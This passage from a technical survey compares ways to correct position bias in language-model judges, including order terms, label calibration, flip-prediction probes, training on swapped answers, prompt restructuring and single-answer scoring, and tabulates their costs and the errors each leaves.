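Newer judges have similar weaknesses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models that, like JEV, return probabilities instead of text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The better answer came first in half of the items. In the log-odds model, a position bias of the same size on every item can lower accuracy towards 50% in such a balanced set but not below it, so the 42% suggests that the tone itself made the judges favour the worse answer.

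More stable judges tend to be more accurate, as in Norman and colleagues' data. Across 13 models, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation between consistency and accuracy of 0.80 on one benchmark and 0.89 on another.

But stable verdicts can contradict one another. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, and no ranking fits all three preferences. Feng and colleagues also counted how many verdicts would have to change before a judge's preferences formed a consistent ranking. Finding such contradictions requires comparing at least three answers to the same question. To detect a preference for length or tone, researchers have to change that feature while keeping the answer's content the same.

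## What other corrections exist, and what do they cost?

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of requests. Most alternatives need only one request per pair, or little more, but require something else, such as a statistical model, access to the judge's internal numbers, or a new round of training.

### An order term in the statistical model

Researchers can add an order term, an advantage for whichever answer comes first, to the Bradley–Terry model of system scores. If i comes first and j second:

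log-odds that i wins = s(i) − s(j) + b

Here s is a system's score and b is the order term, positive for primacy and negative for recency. Davidson and Beaver described an order effect in 1977 as a factor that multiplies the first option's odds, and in this notation that factor is e^b. Ordinary logistic regression can estimate the scores and b together from the verdicts. The ranking then uses only the scores, so the differences between systems don't shrink as they do when researchers average the two orders.

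However, the order has to vary to separate b from the difference in quality. Suppose X always comes first and beats Y 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. The data fit equally well if X is better by 1 and b is 0, if the answers are equal and b is 1, or if X is worse by 1 and b is 2. More comparisons in the same order would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the quality difference and b. If X also wins 50% of the time when it comes second, that adds a second equation, s(X) − s(Y) − b = 0. The quality difference and b must then both be 0.5, and X's win rate without position bias is 62%.

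Cai and colleagues worked out which sets of comparisons are sufficient to estimate the position bias, b. The simplest way is to show some pairs in both orders, but three systems can be enough even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A comes first against B and C, and B comes first against C. The log-odds for the first answer are 1.5 for A over B, 1.5 for B over C, and 2.5 for A over C. A's score advantage over B plus B's over C must equal A's over C, so adding the first two figures and subtracting the third leaves b = 0.5. This method assumes that the judge's preferences fit a single ranking, whereas showing a pair in both orders does not require that assumption.

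Comparing many candidates with one reference that always comes first is never enough, because the order term shifts every candidate by the same amount.

BayesJudge, the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to judges of summaries, also handles ties. Each pair has a preference θ and a tie strength τ, and each judge has an order term β. With answer A first, the chances of the three verdicts are proportional to:

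- A wins: e^(θ + β)
- tie: e^τ
- B wins: e^(−θ − β)

The sign of β reverses when B comes first, so the log-odds of A over B are 2θ + 2β with A first and 2θ − 2β with B first, and τ cancels. θ is a quarter of the sum of these log-odds, and β is a quarter of their difference. If they are 3 and −1, for example, θ is 0.5 and β is 1. One verdict in each order isn't enough to determine the log-odds, so β has to be estimated from many pairs.

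BayesJudge also estimates how each human rater tends to misreport verdicts. On 1,000 simulated pairs, it recovered the biases built into them and predicted new verdicts better than versions that held either kind of bias fixed. It assumes that each judge has one constant β, which may not be true of real judges. A judge that favours the first of two strong answers and the second of two weak ones could get a β near zero, and judging each pair in only one order would then leave both biases uncorrected.

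Cai and colleagues' method, DIAL, fits one term per judge for the effect of answer order, then uses a small number of human votes to bring the ranking closer to people's preferences. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, covering both orders, and report that the method still works when one order is more common than the other. Ranking 20 systems from human votes alone requires estimating 19 independent score differences. If people follow the ranking the judges share, the votes are only needed to estimate how strongly they follow it. If people rank the systems differently from the judges, relying on the judges' ranking adds an error that more votes won't remove, so DIAL adjusts how much it relies on them.

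An order term can't correct every bias. Jian Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a fixed trait, such as length. If a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time in both orders, its quality may be higher by 1 on the log-odds scale, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 1 for length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data gave no information about this split, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same answer can be shown first or second. If each answer always appears in the same position, position becomes a fixed trait too. Length bias can be separated from quality by showing the same content in a short and a long version.

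One correction is to add an order term to the model of a judge's choices. Among 15 judges for which this term was estimated, it was +1.08 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, which means that judge would pick the first of two otherwise equal answers about 75% of the time. It was +0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B (about 59%) and −1.30 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (about 21%). Adding bias terms can also make results worse. For a simulated judge with no bias, the model with bias terms found 79% of the best items, while the plain model found 86%.

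### Dividing out the preference for a label

Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it assigns each label a probability. Chujie Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, estimate how much of that probability a label gets whatever the content, and divide it out. For pairs of answers, their method, PriDe, would work like this:

1. Judge a small sample of pairs, say 5%, in both orders, and record the log-odds of "A" each time.
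2. Average the two figures for each pair. Each answer has the label "A" once, so the quality difference cancels and the preference for "A" remains.
3. Average this preference over the sample, and subtract it from the log-odds of "A" in all other pairs, which need only one order.

Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 88% in one order and 50% in the other. The log-odds are 2 and 0, so the judge's preference for "A" is their average, 1. If "A" gets 62% in a later pair, a log-odds of 0.5, subtracting the preference gives −0.5, or 38%, and the verdict changes to "B".

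When the first answer always has the label "A", the preference for that label includes any preference for first place. It is then the order term b, estimated from probabilities instead of verdicts. With a 5% sample, the method needs an average of 1.05 requests per pair.

The evidence for PriDe comes from multiple-choice exams with four or five options. Across 20 models, it reduced the bias more than averaging over reordered options did, especially when compute was limited. Estimates from 2% of the questions were close to those from 20%. An estimate from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. Estimates may not transfer this well for models that judge pairs of answers, since some favor the first answer on one kind of material and the second on another.

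The letter labels seem to have caused most of the bias on these exams. The researchers measured GPT-3.5's accuracy separately for questions whose correct option was A, B, C or D. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the standard deviation of those four accuracies was 5.5 points. It fell to 1.0 when the model had to write out its chosen option instead of the letter, and overall accuracy hardly changed. For the other models, though, removing the letters usually lowered accuracy. A similar change for a judge would be to ask it to quote the opening words of the better answer.

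PriDe needs the label probabilities, which GPT-3.5 didn't provide, so Chujie Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers per question. Doing that for every pair would cost far more than judging each pair a second time. PriDe also has little effect on a judge that writes its reasons before its verdict, because the label probabilities are then usually close to 0% or 100%. For example, subtracting 1 from the log-odds lowers a 99% probability only to 97%.

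*CalibraEval* (2024) applies calibration to model judges and reports less bias and better accuracy on average. The standard deviation between labels was still about 2 to 7 points after the correction.

Calibration with a content-free prompt is even cheaper. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 a meaningless input such as "N/A" and treated any preference it still showed as bias. For a judge, that would mean having it compare two identical filler answers, which takes one request for the whole dataset. But if ties are allowed, this method could miss a large bias, because the strongly biased judges in the first MT-Bench tests still called identical answers a tie.

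### Predicting which verdicts will flip

If a judge's first verdict showed which pairs would flip, only those pairs would need a second one. *Will the Judge Flip?* tried to predict flips from the model's internal activity just before its verdict. The researchers trained a linear probe, which computes a risk score as a weighted sum of that activity, on 534 JudgeBench pairs that four small judges had compared in both orders.

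They report AUROC, the chance that a pair whose verdict flips gets a higher risk score than a pair whose verdict doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The "simpler signals" in the table are the judge's stated confidence, its label odds, the lengths of the answers and its first verdict.

| Judge | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Probe, JudgeBench | Simpler signals, JudgeBench | Probe, MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
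| Qwen3 1.7B | 50% | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31% | 0.762 | 0.668 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 0.850 | 0.776 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.621 | 0.508 | 0.734 |

The MT-Bench results are encouraging because the probes weren't trained on that benchmark. The flips also don't look like noise. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

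The study didn't test how many requests the probe would save, but a rough estimate is possible if the risk scores of pairs that flip and pairs that don't follow bell curves of equal width. Catching 80% of Qwen3 8B's flips on MT-Bench would mean judging about 35% of the pairs twice, which takes 1.35 requests per pair on average. Undetected flips would remain in about 3% of pairs. For Llama on JudgeBench, catching 80% would take about 1.7 requests per pair, hardly better than the 1.8 needed when choosing pairs at random.

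The probe needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with closed models, and training it requires verdicts from both orders. It also can't detect mistakes that stay the same when the order is swapped. These judges often made such mistakes, so a low predicted risk is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

### Training the judge

Training a judge on both orders of the same pair can make it less sensitive to order. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained open models on GPT-4's verdicts and added copies with the answers and their scores swapped. With 3,500 training examples, the swapped copies reduced a 7B judge's flip rate from 26.6% to 21.1%. Flips towards the first answer fell from 19.8% to 15.3% of pairs. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only slightly, from 75.9% to 76.5%.

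Training on 10,000 examples without swapped copies gave about the same flip rate, 21.8%, and higher agreement, 78.9%. But swapped copies are free, and GPT-4's verdicts cost about 4 cents each, or roughly $260 for the additional 6,500. Giving the judge a reference answer in both training and use lowered the flip rate further, to 18.8%, but someone has to supply a good reference for every question.

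Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (*J1*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge, rewarding it for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. They built 22,000 pairs in which one answer was worse by design, so they could check each verdict. They rewarded one version of the judge for each correct verdict and another only when it chose correctly in both orders.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs from tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the two orders.

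| Training | PPE: flips | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: average accuracy | JudgeBench: flips | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% | 37.4% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
| Each pair in one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 58.0% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 53.9% |
| Each pair in both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 57.3% |
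| Reward only if right in both orders | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 26.0% | 45.4% | 58.5% |

Training on both orders instead of one did not reduce flips on PPE. It did reduce them on JudgeBench, but only by about 18 across 350 pairs.

The stricter reward reduced flips on PPE by 8 points without improving average accuracy. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by about 5 points, but the share it got wrong in both rose by at least 3. Much of the training's effect was therefore to stabilize verdicts, whether or not they were right. With fewer flips, the trained judge is harder to check, because a flip is a sign that a verdict is unreliable.

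A trained judge needs only one request per pair, but the user must have a model they can train and pay for the training. Even after training, the 8B judge flipped over a quarter of its verdicts. A 70B version, trained on both orders without the stricter reward, flipped on 21–22% of pairs.

### Changing how the judge reads the answers

PORTIA, the method in *Split and Merge* (2023), changes the layout of the prompt by dividing both answers into segments and aligning those with similar content. If both answers explain how to repair a bicycle tyre, the prompt could place the two passages on finding the hole together, then the two on applying the patch. Corresponding passages are then closer together, and neither answer appears in full before the other begins.

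The paper reports that this reduced position bias and made open models such as Llama 2 more consistent. The method works through the prompt, so it can also be used with closed models. But one segment in each group still has to come first, and cutting up an answer could hide faults in its structure. The method seems poorly suited to mathematical proofs, or to two answers that take entirely different approaches.

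Ziqi Wang and colleagues instead change the model's attention with a method called PINE, which lets each answer attend to the other. PINE estimates each text's importance from the attention between the texts, then assigns positions by importance instead of by order in the prompt. Simply blocking attention between the two answers had made their judges much less accurate.

The calculation is then the same whichever answer the prompt lists first, so swapping them should never change the verdict. The method does not remove preferences for length or style, or for the label "A" if an answer keeps that label when the two swap places. It also needs the model's code and weights, and the extra attention calculations slow it down.

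### Scoring each answer alone

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't favour the first of two. If the scores differ, the answer with the higher score wins. Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge on the same pairs as a pairwise judge, rewarding it when the better answer got the higher score. Their single-answer judge did better than the pairwise judge when a pairwise verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders.

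That comparison counts every flip as an error, but averaging the two orders would give each flip half credit. In the last two columns below, flips and tied scores both get half credit. The pairwise 8B judge is the one with the stricter reward.

| Judge | Benchmark | Pairwise, right in both orders | Scored alone, right answer higher | Pairwise, flips as half | Scored alone, ties as half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
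| J1 8B | PPE | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
| J1 8B | JudgeBench | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| J1 70B | PPE | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| J1 70B | JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

On this basis, scoring each answer alone is slightly better for the 8B judge and slightly worse for the 70B one. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer requests when there are many answers. Ten answers to one question need 10 requests, while comparing every pair in both orders needs 90.

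Scoring each answer alone still involves an order, because the prompt usually lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open models with a five-point scale. It used ten versions of the list for each item: 1-2-3-4-5, its four rotations (2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the same five lists reversed. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge that ignores position should choose each position 20% of the time.

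On SummEval's summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B chose the first more often than the last, 27.8% to 16.8%, while GPT-OSS 120B was almost even. When models scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

Averaging over the ten lists removes position bias but improved agreement with human scores mainly for strongly biased judges. For GPT-OSS 20B on SummEval, the correlation with human scores was 0.083 higher than with ten runs of one fixed list. For the judges that benefited, five lists gave about 85% of the improvement that ten did.

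The order of the list also changed the top-ranked answer on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge. Some of these changes may be broken ties, since four answers scored on a five-point scale often tie, and averaging their scores over ten lists separates them.

Using five lists raises the number of requests for a single pair to ten, compared with two for judging it in both orders. With six answers to the same question, scoring each answer alone and judging every pair in both orders both take 30 requests, and with more answers, scoring alone takes fewer.

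### Costs and remaining errors

The request counts below exclude training. None of these methods removes errors that a judge makes regardless of order, so the table lists only the other problems that remain.

| Correction | Requests per pair | Access needed | What remains | Tests on models from 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order term | 1, if the order varies across pairs | Verdicts | Bias that differs between kinds of pairs | Yes, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
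| Label calibration | About 1.05 with a 5% sample | Label probabilities | Bias that differs from the sample's average | None; the studies date from 2023 and 2024 |
| Flip prediction | 1.35–1.7 to catch 80% of flips (rough estimate) | Internal activity | Flips the probe misses | Yes, but only Qwen3 models up to 8B |
| Training on swapped copies | 1 | A model you can train | Flips on 21% of pairs (JudgeLM 7B), 28–37% (J1 8B) | None; J1 used Llama models from 2024 |
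| Reward for being right in both orders | 1 | A model you can train | Flips on 26–29% of pairs (J1 8B) | None; J1 used Llama models from 2024 |
| Aligned segments | At least 1, plus splitting and matching | Prompt only | Order within each group of segments | None; the study dates from 2023 |
| Attention that ignores order | 1, but slower | Code and weights | Preference for a label | None; the study dates from 2024 |
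| Scoring each answer alone | 2, or 10 with five score lists | Prompt only | Ties on 8–17% of pairs (J1), preference for a place in the score list | Yes, for the score list: GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 |
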